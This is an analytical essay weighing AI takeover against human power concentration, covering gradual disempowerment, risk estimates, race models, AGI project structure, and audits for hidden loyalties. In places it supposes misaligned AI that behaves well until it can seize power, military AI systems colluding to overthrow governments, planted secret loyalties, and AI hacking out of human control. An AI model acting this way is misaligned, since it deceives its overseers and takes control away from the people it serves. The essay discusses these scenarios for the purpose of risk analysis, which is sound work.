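A commenter on *The technology of liberalism* doubts that economic usefulness was ever people's main protection against their rulers. A slave in a diamond mine can be very productive and have no power. The commenter thinks rulers became less brutal when more people could threaten them, as when it became easy to teach a peasant to shoot a knight. If so, people might keep some power after losing their jobs. Goldstein and Salib similarly suggest that if powerful weapons become cheap, leaders may have more to fear from citizens than they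 do now.

But Bostrom's enforcer would have to keep these weapons away from citizens. A state that could reliably prevent home-made plagues could probably also prevent a revolution. If the security argument is right, the public can't rely on its ability to threaten rulers for protection.

### Rivalry without a human winner

A balance between several AI powers would stop any of them from ruling the world, and it may seem to be the best protection left because rivalry between states doesn't depend on workers. But it might not protect the people living under those powers, because rivalry drives people out of power in the process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

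The argument starts from the fact that people currently both make and buy most of what the economy produces. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces workers, their income falls, and so does their influence over what companies make. Competition pushes companies to replace people anyway, and AI may have an unfair advantage because governments tax and regulate employment but have few equivalent rules for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a job, fewer will train for it, so employers will need the machines even more.

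Governments face the same pressure. Suppose two blocs start with equal economies, and one grows five percentage points more slowly each year because it keeps people in charge of important decisions. After 20 years, the other economy is about 2.7 times as large. The leaders of the slower bloc may care about their citizens and still decide that they can't risk falling further behind.

Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers would eventually die out. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could keep spreading such ideas without human followers.

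This contest may have no winner, because the executives and officials who replace their staff with AI come under the same pressure to hand over their own decisions to it. People might become richer while losing their influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

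Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, in which the state taxes AI and gives people the money, because it makes people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. They compare this to oil states that can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) illustrates the effect of competition with a mathematical model in which people bargain with AI systems. The faster the more successful systems replace the others, the sooner the average person ends up worse off than before AI. Most people can fall below the old average even while the current average stays above it, because they have little bargaining power when someone else could take their place. The parameters are only illustrative, so the model doesn't predict when this would happen.

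A balance of power between governments could also fail if their AI systems are misaligned. Cotra suggests that the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might then cooperate to overthrow both governments, even if the two systems had different goals.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress will continue without interruption. A war, a financial crisis or a revolt by unemployed voters could interrupt it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people who hand decisions to AI can still recover control as long as they keep real decision rights, can replace the AI, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition erodes these safeguards too. Their mechanism is plausible, but it is uncertain whether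 it would work faster than voters could respond.

### Whose support a ruler needs

Goldstein and Salib think voters would respond in time because they don't want to starve and politicians want to be re-elected. They draw on selectorate theory, which holds that how leaders treat people depends on whose support they need. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. In a democracy that is roughly half the voters, but in a dictatorship it may be a few generals and officials.

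Suppose a leader can spend $10 billion either on a public health programme worth $1,000 to every citizen or on payments to the people the leader depends on to stay in power. If there are 1,000 of them, the leader can secure their loyalty by paying them $10 million each. If there are 20 million, they would get only $500 each, so the health programme is the better way to stay in power. In general, with a budget *R* and a public good worth *v* to each person, the public good is the better choice when the leader depends on more than *R*/*v* people, which is 10 million here.

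The theory doesn't depend on any of these people having jobs. Goldstein and Salib argue that even if one private company owned all the AI, a majority of voters could tax the company heavily, regulate it or seize it. People would then have money to spend, and companies would still have to make what people wanted.

They also dispute the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi's theory of these states applies to income from abroad that only a few people help produce, and he explicitly excludes domestic income. A government that taxed AI would still depend on the AI's owners, who could shut down production or refuse to pay. Norway earns a great deal from oil, and its government is still accountable to voters.

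This is a strong reply to the claim that a government must ignore people whose taxes it doesn't need. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so it is better evidence that established institutions can survive such wealth than that new ones would appear. And if a few people own the AI, they are the ones who can threaten to stop production. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership, but this assumes that voters win the initial dispute over taxes.

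The more serious problem is that an election determines the winning coalition only if the people with guns respect the result. If AI that obeys the president replaces them, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns it could, the president's winning coalition could shrink to whoever maintains the AI. Goldstein and Salib say taking away the vote requires either broad consent or a coup, but obedient AI makes coups easier. They also suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might resist a ruler and demand a share of the wealth. That could restrain the ruler without helping ordinary people.

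Selectorate theory therefore gives reason for hope mainly where democracy is already secure and the armed forces obey the law. If a ruler can ignore an election, the theory predicts that the ruler will reward a very small group.

### If some concentration is unavoidable

The most convincing arguments that concentrated power is inevitable are compatible with outcomes far short of a world dictator. In a world with three AI companies and an agency that can shut down weapons laboratories, power would be more concentrated than it is today, but voters and courts might still be able to remove the people in charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* describes liberal democracy as a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy, and expresses hope for a state that uses AI but remains constrained.

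If an unaccountable group were certain to take control whatever anyone did, it would be better to work on alignment, or on influencing what that group wants, than on prevention. But few people have grounds for such certainty. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it will happen whatever people do, a 20% chance that it won't happen even if nobody tries to prevent it, and a 20% chance that it depends on what people do now. Prevention could then avert at most a fifth of the possible loss. That weakens the case for making prevention the priority, but the case could survive if the loss is large enough and few people are working to prevent it.

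If some concentration of power is unavoidable, the aim becomes making it accountable. Others would need to be able to find out what the holder was doing, refuse to take part, and remove the holder even if the holder resisted. Accountability of this kind is still a way of preventing extreme power concentration.

Democratic control of a government is only a partial substitute for preventing it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. American voters might restrain their own government if it held one, but a commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* points out that more than 95% of the world's people aren't American and would have no say. To be protected, they would need a treaty, a share in controlling the AI, or a rival strong enough to resist the United States.

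These arrangements have to be in place before anyone holds the power, because someone who can defeat everyone else has no need to accept them afterwards. Bostrom notes that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a new weapon might leave only days to respond. A government that waited for the emergency would probably give the power to whoever could act fastest and leave the question of how to take it back until later.

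## How likely and how bad each outcome is

Even if people can prevent some concentration of power, whether they should prioritize this depends partly on how human takeover compares with AI takeover. The comparison requires estimating how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. All of these estimates are guesses, but simple arithmetic helps identify which ones matter most.

### The chance that a few people end up in control

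nonplus published the 23% estimate in November 2026, along with a breakdown by route. Besides the alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company, the largest route is a dictatorship overtaking the democracies in AI. An American who worries only about Beijing would overlook the danger from the White House, and one who worries only about the White House would overlook Beijing. If routes through a company leader alone account for 8 of the 23 percentage points, about 15 remain for everything else.

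The figures combine direct guesses with the results of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Splitting a guess into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but small errors multiply, as they do with Carlsmith's premises. If a route has four steps, raising the chance of each from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the overall chance, from 13% to 24%. This is why nonplus gives wide ranges.

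The estimate doesn't cover every decisive strategic advantage. It leaves out a ruling party of a thousand people, and a democracy that dominates the world while its voters stay in charge. It also leaves out a coup in one country unless the plotters go on to control everyone's future. *AI-enabled coups* suggests they might, because the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world could be to first seize the United States or whichever country led in AI.

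### Estimates of AI takeover

Published estimates of the danger from misaligned AI range from 5% to more than 90%, but they measure different things. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he more than doubled a year later. In 2025, MIRI's research leaders estimated a more than 90% chance of human extinction if governments do little.

Carlsmith's figure includes the chance that nobody builds such AI by 2070, while nonplus assumes that superintelligence arrives. If that chance were one in three, Carlsmith's 5% would rise to 7.5% assuming the AI is built by then. MIRI's figure would fall if it included the chance that governments act.

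Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that he expects AI takeover and human extinction by default. He gives a 25–30% chance to a better future, in which countries enforce agreements on AI and decide democratically what values superintelligent systems should have. The remaining 70–75% includes outcomes other than AI takeover. If every other future ended in either AI takeover or concentration, with concentration occurring at nonplus's rate, the chance of AI takeover would be 61–68%.

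Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher David Dalrymple puts existential risk from AI at 5% or more, even though he finds current models better aligned than he expected. Existential risk can include engineered plagues and permanent dictatorship as well as AI takeover, so comparing it with the risk of human takeover might count some of the same outcomes on both sides.

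### Where the two dangers balance

Let *p* be the chance of AI takeover, and suppose that developers have solved alignment whenever takeover doesn't happen. The chance of extreme concentration is then 0.23(1 − *p*), which equals the chance of takeover when *p* is 0.23/1.23, or about 19%.

They may not be equally bad. If human takeover is *k* times as bad as AI takeover, the expected losses are equal when

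*p* = 0.23*k*/(1 + 0.23*k*).

This balance point is about 10% if human takeover is half as bad as AI takeover, and about 32% if it is twice as bad. Even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad, it is the larger danger for anyone who puts the probability of AI takeover below 2%. The table gives the value of *k* at which the two expected losses are equal for several values of *p*.

| Chance of AI takeover | Similar to the estimate of | Chance of extreme concentration | *k* needed for equal losses |
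|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | Carlsmith (2021) | 22% | 0.23 |
| 10% | Carlsmith (2022) | 21% | 0.48 |
| 19% | | 19% | 1 |
| 50% | | 12% | 4.3 |
| 90% | MIRI (2025) | 2% | 39 |

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's first estimate should therefore consider human takeover the larger danger if it would be even a quarter as bad as AI takeover, whereas someone who agrees with MIRI should do so only if it would be 39 times as bad. Much of the disagreement over which danger is larger comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is.

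The balance point also depends on the 23% chance of concentration given solved alignment. If that chance were 10%, the two outcomes would be equally likely at a *p* of 9%, and if it were 40%, at a *p* of 29%.

The assumption that no AI takeover means solved alignment is also doubtful. People might stop building more powerful AI, or manage to keep misaligned systems under control. nonplus's estimate doesn't apply to those futures. Suppose they make up half of the futures without an AI takeover, and the chance of extreme concentration in them is 10%. The average chance of extreme concentration without a takeover is 16.5%, and the balance point drops from 19% to 14%.

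Some bad futures, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, involve neither kind of takeover. One could reasonably count them as AI risk if AI systems end up in charge, but they belong with concentration of power if a few owners do. Because the two-way comparison leaves these futures out, it understates the total danger and could be off in either direction.

### Whether solving alignment could make things worse

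An aligned AI can serve a dictator, so some people worry that solving alignment would do more harm than good. If the loss from AI takeover is 1, the total expected loss is

*p* + 0.23*k*(1 − *p*) = 0.23*k* + *p*(1 − 0.23*k*).

Reducing *p* reduces this total unless 0.23*k* is greater than 1, which requires human takeover to be more than about 4.3 times as bad as AI takeover. Removing one percentage point of AI takeover risk reduces the total loss by 0.77 points if the two outcomes are equally bad, and by 0.54 points if human takeover is twice as bad. The danger of human takeover therefore makes alignment less valuable, but alignment becomes harmful only on an extreme view of how much worse human takeover would be.

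If a good future has a value of 1 and an empty world has a value of 0, human takeover could be more than 4.3 times as bad as AI takeover in two ways. The first is extreme. If AI takeover destroys everything of value, a human ruler would have to create a world worth less than about −3.3, where suffering outweighs everything good by more than three times the value of a good future. The second is that AI takeover is mild. If an AI ruler preserved 80% of the value of a good future and a human ruler only 10%, the losses would be 0.2 and 0.9, making human takeover 4.5 times as bad.

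This calculation keeps the 23% fixed, but alignment research could lower it by teaching AI to refuse illegal orders, or raise it by making AI obey its owner in everything.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) gives a different reason to doubt alignment as a goal. Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence gives people and the dangerous technologies it makes easier to build, rather than AI escaping control. He argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. This objection can apply even if human takeover is less than 4.3 times as bad as AI takeover. If the two are equally bad, work that removes one percentage point of AI takeover risk does harm overall if it adds more than about 0.77 points to the risk of an equally bad catastrophe from misuse.

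The effect of technical safety work on the pace of AI development probably depends on the kind of work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it a better product, and the sales help pay for the next model. A method for detecting hidden goals has less commercial value, so it is less likely to speed up development.

### Whether a person would rule worse than an AI

In a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that *k* may well be above 1. He first compares the average person with the average AI. Selfishness and cruelty were often advantageous in human evolution, and people still often benefit from them. Developers reward AI for being helpful and kind, and can watch its behaviour far more closely than society can watch a person's. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly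 chosen human would.

But an AI that takes over is unlike the average AI, because its takeover would suggest that alignment had failed badly. Its values could also be much stranger than any person's. Suppose we score values so that higher is better, and people have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems have an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those with scores below −2 seize power, the AI systems that do so will average about −3.6 and the humans about −2.4. The AI systems that seize power have worse values than the humans who do, even though AI systems score better on average, because AI systems' values vary more.

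Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. Developers might fail to teach an AI that respect but still give it decent goals. If seizing power were unrelated to the score, the AI systems that did it would still average 1. He also doubts that an AI would care about something completely alien, because he expects AI and people to divide the world into similar concepts.

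Davidson also expects people who seize power to be more narcissistic, manipulative and callous than most. They might be sadistic or want revenge, which he considers less likely in an AI. A human ruler might also make disastrous mistakes, for example when dealing with threats, but could avoid them by following an AI's advice.

Davidson's main reservation concerns how developers will train future AI. Much of the training will probably consist of automated tasks such as writing software, with rewards for success rather than kindness. An AI trained this way might care about steady progress and the efficient use of resources, and might waste much of the future on things people don't value. He suggests instead training a coding AI in a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers, and developers would sometimes grade how it treated them. Overall, he leans towards thinking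 AI takeover would be less bad.

### Why readers disagreed

Some readers of the forum version, *human takeover might be worse than ai takeover*, weren't convinced. One said the arguments left him thinking human takeover would be better in expectation, though he was very uncertain.

Several participants objected to the claim that today's friendly AI indicates what values an AI that takes over would have. A misaligned AI might behave well until it had a chance to seize power, so its good behaviour would reveal little about its goals. Davidson replied that he expected Claude to stay kind even if it knew it had complete power over someone. Another participant added that if an AI plays a kind character in every relevant situation, it makes no practical difference whether the kindness is a mask. But no AI has ruled the world, so nobody can check whether one would stay kind in that situation.

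Laboratory games provide a little evidence. In one experiment that a reader cited, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In another, groups of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to help each other, while groups based on GPT-4o ended up refusing to. These models are old, had no money at stake, and behaved very differently from one another. The experiments suggest that an AI can be more cooperative than people in a game, but they are poor evidence of how an AI would behave after overthrowing a government.

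Another objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trying things and receiving rewards. AI systems trained this way have repeatedly learned goals their developers didn't intend. Researchers can usually work out what the goal was in simple cases, such as a system that was supposed to identify tumours but had learned to identify rulers. The reader who made this objection expects the goals of more complex systems to be much harder to describe in human terms, but admitted to having no strong evidence for this.

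The most useful reply was that Davidson may be right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. If alignment is hard, AI is more likely to take over and more likely to have terrible values when it does. *p* and *k* therefore aren't independent, and putting an average of each into the formula can be misleading.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, AI takeover has a 5% chance and human takeover is twice as bad as AI takeover. If it is hard, AI takeover has a 60% chance and human takeover is half as bad. With the average values, a *p* of 32.5% and a *k* of 1.25, the expected loss from human takeover is about 60% of the expected loss from AI takeover. But if human takeover is equally bad in both cases, calculating the losses for each case before combining them gives only about 25%. The fig
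ures differ because AI takeover is both more likely and worse when alignment is hard, which the averages don't reflect.

A similar point favours Davidson. Alignment research changes the outcome mainly when alignment would otherwise narrowly fail. An AI that narrowly missed its developers' intentions would probably keep some human values, so preventing its takeover would do less good than preventing one by an AI with random goals. This matters to a researcher deciding what her work could achieve, even if she expects the typical AI takeover to be much worse.

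### What a ruler would do with absolute power

One reader thought human takeover was clearly better than AI takeover because an AI is much more likely to exterminate humanity, which almost no competent person wants to do. Another replied that earlier conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. Hitler, for example, protected his inner circle while he murdered millions of others, and he might have killed far more if he could have replaced anyone with a machine.

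The first reader answered that most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, involves other people. A ruler may want love, admiration or fear, and might not enjoy them as much from a machine. The second reader expects AI to become better company than people in nearly every way. The first reader's view seems more plausible for most rulers, but it is only a little reassuring, because a ruler who kept people alive in order to frighten them would avoid extinction without giving them lives worth having.

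A ruler could also be generous at little cost. In the discussion, one participant described a common model in which satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so people always want more but care less about each extra dollar. Suppose a ruler keeps a share *x* of all resources and chooses it to maximise

(1 − *a*) ln *x* + *a* ln(1 − *x*),

where *a* is how much weight the ruler gives to everyone else. The best choice is to give away exactly the share *a*. A ruler who gave other people only 1% of the weight would give them 1% of everything. If the ruler controlled the resources of space, that could make everyone on Earth extremely rich by today's standards.

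Whether this would be a good outcome depends on what makes a future valuable, so people who expect the same behaviour from the ruler could choose very different values of *k*. If it is enough that everyone alive has a good life, *k* could be close to 0. If the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, and the ruler wastes his share, 99% of the value is lost and *k* is close to 1. But the same participant warned that someone willing to take over the world would probably resemble a brutal dictator more than a typical person.

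Trade might improve matters if there were several rulers, and nonplus's definition allows up to 24. A ruler who cared mainly about Earth could give up distant resources in exchange for more influence here. Trade would help everyone else much less, because they would have little that the rulers needed.

A ruler might also reconsider his values. Davidson points out that people often behave badly to gain or keep power, so someone with absolute power and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat others. A superintelligence could show the ruler the consequences of his choices and the best arguments against them. But he would have to want to listen, and having secure power wouldn't remove a taste for cruelty or a desire for revenge.

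Even if few rulers would be cruel, they can greatly affect how bad human takeover is on average. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and an empty world 0. If 95% of rulers would create a world worth 0.6 and the other 5%, who are cruel, would create one worth −5, the average is 0.32, so human takeover is about two-thirds as bad as the loss of everything. If the cruel rulers' worlds are worth −20 instead, the average falls to −0.43 and human takeover is 1.4 times as bad. Someone's estimate of *k* may therefore depend mostly on how bad they think the worst few rulers would be.

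Who ends up ruling also depends on how they take power. One reader worried most about people who steal an AI model, because anyone able and willing to break into a leading company is probably worse than whoever would control a well-guarded superintelligence. A single value of *k* has to be an average across thieves, dictators and elected presidents who refuse to leave office.

The ratio *k*, the loss from human takeover divided by the loss from AI takeover, also depends on how good the future would be without either. Hadshar notes that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, and one participant in the discussion doubted that even the US government would use AI-enabled control of the world well. If ordinary politics would waste much of the future's value, less is lost when a moderately bad ruler replaces it. Suppose human takeover leads to a world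 worth 0.4 and AI takeover to one worth 0. If the future without a takeover is worth 1, the losses are 0.6 and 1, and *k* is 0.6. If that future is worth only 0.6, the losses are 0.2 and 0.6, and *k* falls to about 0.33.

### Whether the damage is permanent

Extinction can't be undone, whereas a dictator might die, change his mind or have kinder heirs. One reader argued that nearly all human takeovers would therefore be easier to recover from than most AI takeovers. Davidson replied that a ruler would ask his superintelligence how to cement his power, and that it might make him immortal, protect him from assassins and replace the people whose opinions could have influenced him. The reader accepted this but still thought a person would be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence.

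How much this matters depends on how far ahead one looks. If a dictatorship has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts 100 years on average. That is about as bad as a permanent dictatorship for someone who counts only the people alive today, but it is only 0.01% of the next million years. Someone who counts that whole period would attribute almost all the loss to takeovers that last indefinitely. If one in five takeovers lasted indefinitely, and a permanent dictatorship were half as bad as AI takeover, *k* would be about 0.1 on this longer view and the balance point about 2%.

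That calculation may not fit nonplus's estimate, because controlling "the future" presumably means more than ruling for a century. If the 23% already excludes temporary dictatorships, reducing *k* to account for them would adjust for them twice.

### Where the next effort should go

What the next researcher should work on depends on how neglected each problem is, as well as on its expected loss. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and his co-authors called such coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main groups working on power concentration. Its author belongs to one of these groups and so has an interest in attracting more people to the field, but Hadshar's count of a few dozen researchers also suggests that the field is very small. In *New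 80k problem profile*, Hadshar calls her profile one of the only write-ups of the overall risk.

A simple model shows how much neglect could matter. If each doubling of the number of researchers reduces a danger by the same fraction, the value of one more researcher is roughly proportional to the expected loss divided by the number already working on it. With a 30% chance of AI takeover and equally bad outcomes, the expected loss is 0.30 from misalignment and 0.16 from concentration of power. If 1,000 people worked on misalignment and 40 on concentration of power, one more person would do about 13 times as much good working on the latter.

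This advantage would disappear if concentration were 13 times as hard to make progress on, which is possible. An alignment researcher can test an idea on a model and try again the next day. Someone working on concentration may have to persuade a government to limit its own power, and might not know for years whether the effort helped. But small fields can contain easy problems that nobody has tried yet, such as drafting rules on whom a military AI should obey, in which case the first few people would achieve much more than the hundredth.

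Timing matters too, because some problems can wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to squeeze a century of technological progress into a few years. People would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including decisions about new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that everything depends on alignment, with humanity either losing control of AI or using aligned superintelligence to solve its other problems.

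MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave to aligned superintelligence. A problem isn't safe to leave if it arises, or the chance to solve it disappears, before that help is available. They also consider changing when and how people use superintelligent help, since advice is useless if it comes too late or if leaders ignore it.

New bioweapons fail this test if weaker AI can design them. The division of distant galaxies might pass, unless somebody claims them first. Human takeover does badly, because plotters might not need superintelligence and because it is easier to decide whom military AI should obey before an army depends on it. Even if superintelligence arrived in time, it would help whoever controlled it, so nobody else could rely on it to stop that person from staging a coup.

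Misalignment fails the test even more plainly, since aligned superintelligence can't help until somebody has aligned it. Weaker AI can help with alignment research, but people have to be able to trust its results. Misalignment and human takeover both fail, so the test doesn't rank one above the other, though it puts both ahead of problems that can wait. Some parts of the concentration problem can wait. Voters could put off deciding how best to share the wealth from AI until they had better advice, provided they still had the power to tax its owners by then.

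## Where the remedies for one danger help or harm the other

The ranking of the two dangers matters most when a measure against one makes the other worse. Competition between AI developers is the clearest case. If several companies have equally good AI, none of them can overpower the rest, but each has less time for safety work before a competitor overtakes it. Cotra considers limiting the leader's power by keeping several companies level, but sets the idea aside because it would leave less slack for alignment and the balance would be hard to engineer precisely.

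### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this conflict, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

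A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

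*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1, using the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in all these cases, but the model also covers cases where they make it less likely. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (*µ* is 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

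Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team is as careful as it can be without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut corners and overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, so with an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2. A longer lead allows more safety, and Anthropic wants a long American lead for the same reason.

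The effect of information is a problem for people who worry about concentrated power, because they want companies to reveal what their AI can do. Evaluators could reduce the problem by reporting to regulators instead of competitors. The model also doesn't cover sharing information about precautions, which might help teams agree to match each other's precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, but their model includes only the teams' own interests. It leaves out the main objection to merging, which is the harm a winner could do by abusing working AI. Suppose two well-regulated companies together have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and, if they avoid it, a 5% chance that the winner seizes power. The overall chance of a bad outcome is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If both outcomes are equally bad, merging the companies would be a mistake if the merged project had more than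 a 14.5% chance of seizing power, even if merging removed all risk of an accident.

Reducing enmity has no such drawback. In the model, when two teams know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk from 50% to zero without giving anyone a monopoly. Building trust and sharing discoveries would therefore help with both dangers, though reducing enmity between real rivals is harder than reducing it in a model.

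### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider merging Western AGI projects into one. This would end the race between Western companies, but the benefit might be modest because teams within the project could still compete, and regulation could slow the companies even without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

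Pooling the West's chips in one project could lengthen or shorten its lead over China. A longer lead might leave more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the West down by blockading Taiwan. A large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. If its supporters justified it as a way to beat China, politicians would find it harder to pause even with a long lead.

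Having a single project involves a similar trade-off for theft. It would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target. A very large project might also give spies more people and buildings to exploit than several small companies do.

The effect on power is clearer. A merger would remove the competitors most able to expose wrongdoing. It would also remove the main reason to sell good AI cheaply, so everyone outside the merged project would have less of it. The project would probably work closely with the White House, since it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with rival companies. Officials could let many firms adapt and sell the project's models, and could limit its right to lobby or buy media companies. But these measures would depend on policy rather than competition, and a powerful project might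 ignore them.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AI development is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. They hadn't modelled how the risks compare, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might prefer centralising, but only if they also believed China wouldn't speed up enough to cancel the benefit.

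More developers also means more chances for one of them to lose control of its AI. If each of five companies had an independent 5% chance of losing control, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. The true figure is probably lower, because companies use similar methods and one careful company could find a solution to alignment and share it with the rest.

Hadshar and Davidson think the number of AI projects matters less than whether the arrangement, one central project or several separate ones, is a good or bad version of its kind. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with private companies to develop and sell. Or separate companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both designs separate the power to build AI from some of the power to use or approve it.

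They also suggest limiting the leader directly, by making it sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the buyers would be about 11 months behind, a longer lead than the top American companies have today. If progress became five times as fast, they would be only about two months behind, so the leader's lead would shrink just as each month of it became more valuable. But someone could then steal the weights from any of the buyers as well as from the leader.

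### Releasing the weights to everyone

Open weights protect more strongly against exclusive access, because anyone can keep using a downloaded model whatever its developer or a government later decides, although someone with few chips can run only a few copies. But nobody can recall the model if researchers later find that it is misaligned, and users can train away its refusals.

Coups become more likely when few people have a dangerous capability, and terrorism becomes more likely when many do, so *AI-enabled coups* asks who should be able to use each capability. Keeping a capability from everyone might be safest only if nobody can get around the restrictions, since an insider who did would be the only person who had it.

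The coup report would therefore share different abilities with different people:

- Several government bodies would oversee military research, but few people would have access to it.
- People who defend critical software would get hacking abilities before anyone else, under close monitoring.
- A company's employees and auditors would have its best AI research systems, so that its leaders couldn't use them to hide a loyalty that nobody else could find.
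- Strategic advice would usually be available to the public. If that were too dangerous, it would go to all political parties, among others.

This is more sensible than treating all openness alike, but one general-purpose model may have all of these abilities. A company would then need to reliably block some of them for some users, which is much easier when the model stays on the company's servers.

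### Finding hidden loyalties and hidden goals

Some remedies help with both dangers. An alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has hidden objectives, can look for a loyalty that a plotter planted as well as a goal that training produced by accident.

Auditors' ability to find a model's hidden objectives depends heavily on their access. *AI-enabled coups* cites an experiment in which auditors searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams that could examine the training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The paper also recommends that auditors see the training code and its change history, because building a sophisticated secret loyalty into a model might require unusual code.

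These records are more useful for detecting deliberate plots than accidental misalignment. Somebody has to write the data or code that creates a secret loyalty, but ordinary training can produce a bad goal without any suspicious file. A clean record is therefore weak evidence against misalignment, and auditors looking for an accidental goal have to rely more on the model's behaviour and internal activity.

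A company could also compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights immediately after training and store it in several places. If the weights later changed, the fingerprint would no longer match. This would detect a secret loyalty added after training, but not one added during training. Audits could also fail if the company has better AI than its auditors, or if the auditors use an AI with the same loyalty.

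### AI that obeys the law before its owner

A company could require its AI to put the law above its owner's orders. It would write this rule into the document that describes how the AI should behave, train the AI to follow it, and pay independent groups to look for situations where it doesn't. An AI that reliably followed the law would refuse to help with a coup, and would also refuse to steal computing power or hack its way out of human control.

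The simplest way to defeat this protection is to change the law. Suppose a ruling party lets the president postpone elections indefinitely, and judges he appointed uphold the change. Human officers might refuse to enforce the change, but a law-following AI army would not. Developers could train the AI to refuse certain acts regardless of the law, but then voters couldn't change those rules through legislation, even if the developers had chosen them badly.

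The law also leaves gaps. It may not forbid inserting a secret loyalty into an AI, and it can be unclear which of two rival authorities is legitimate. Ambitious people can gain power legally through lobbying, and each conversation with an AI may look harmless on its own. *AI-enabled coups* recommends recording how people use AI and reviewing the patterns over time. That works only if a plotter needs many answers. In an army, one wrong answer could be enough, so the report argues that the military should not deploy AI until it is much more reliable.

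The coup report also recommends keeping any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, and the army could buy systems from several companies. But if one company's AI designed all of those systems, they could share the same hidden loyalty. These arrangements would still help if the AI followed the law imperfectly, so they are a useful second defence.

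Governments might agree to some of these limits in their contracts with AI companies, which an official can't rewrite alone. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can punish a supplier that insists on limits, so contracts are a stronger check when all the leading suppliers ask for the same terms.

### Dividing control inside a company

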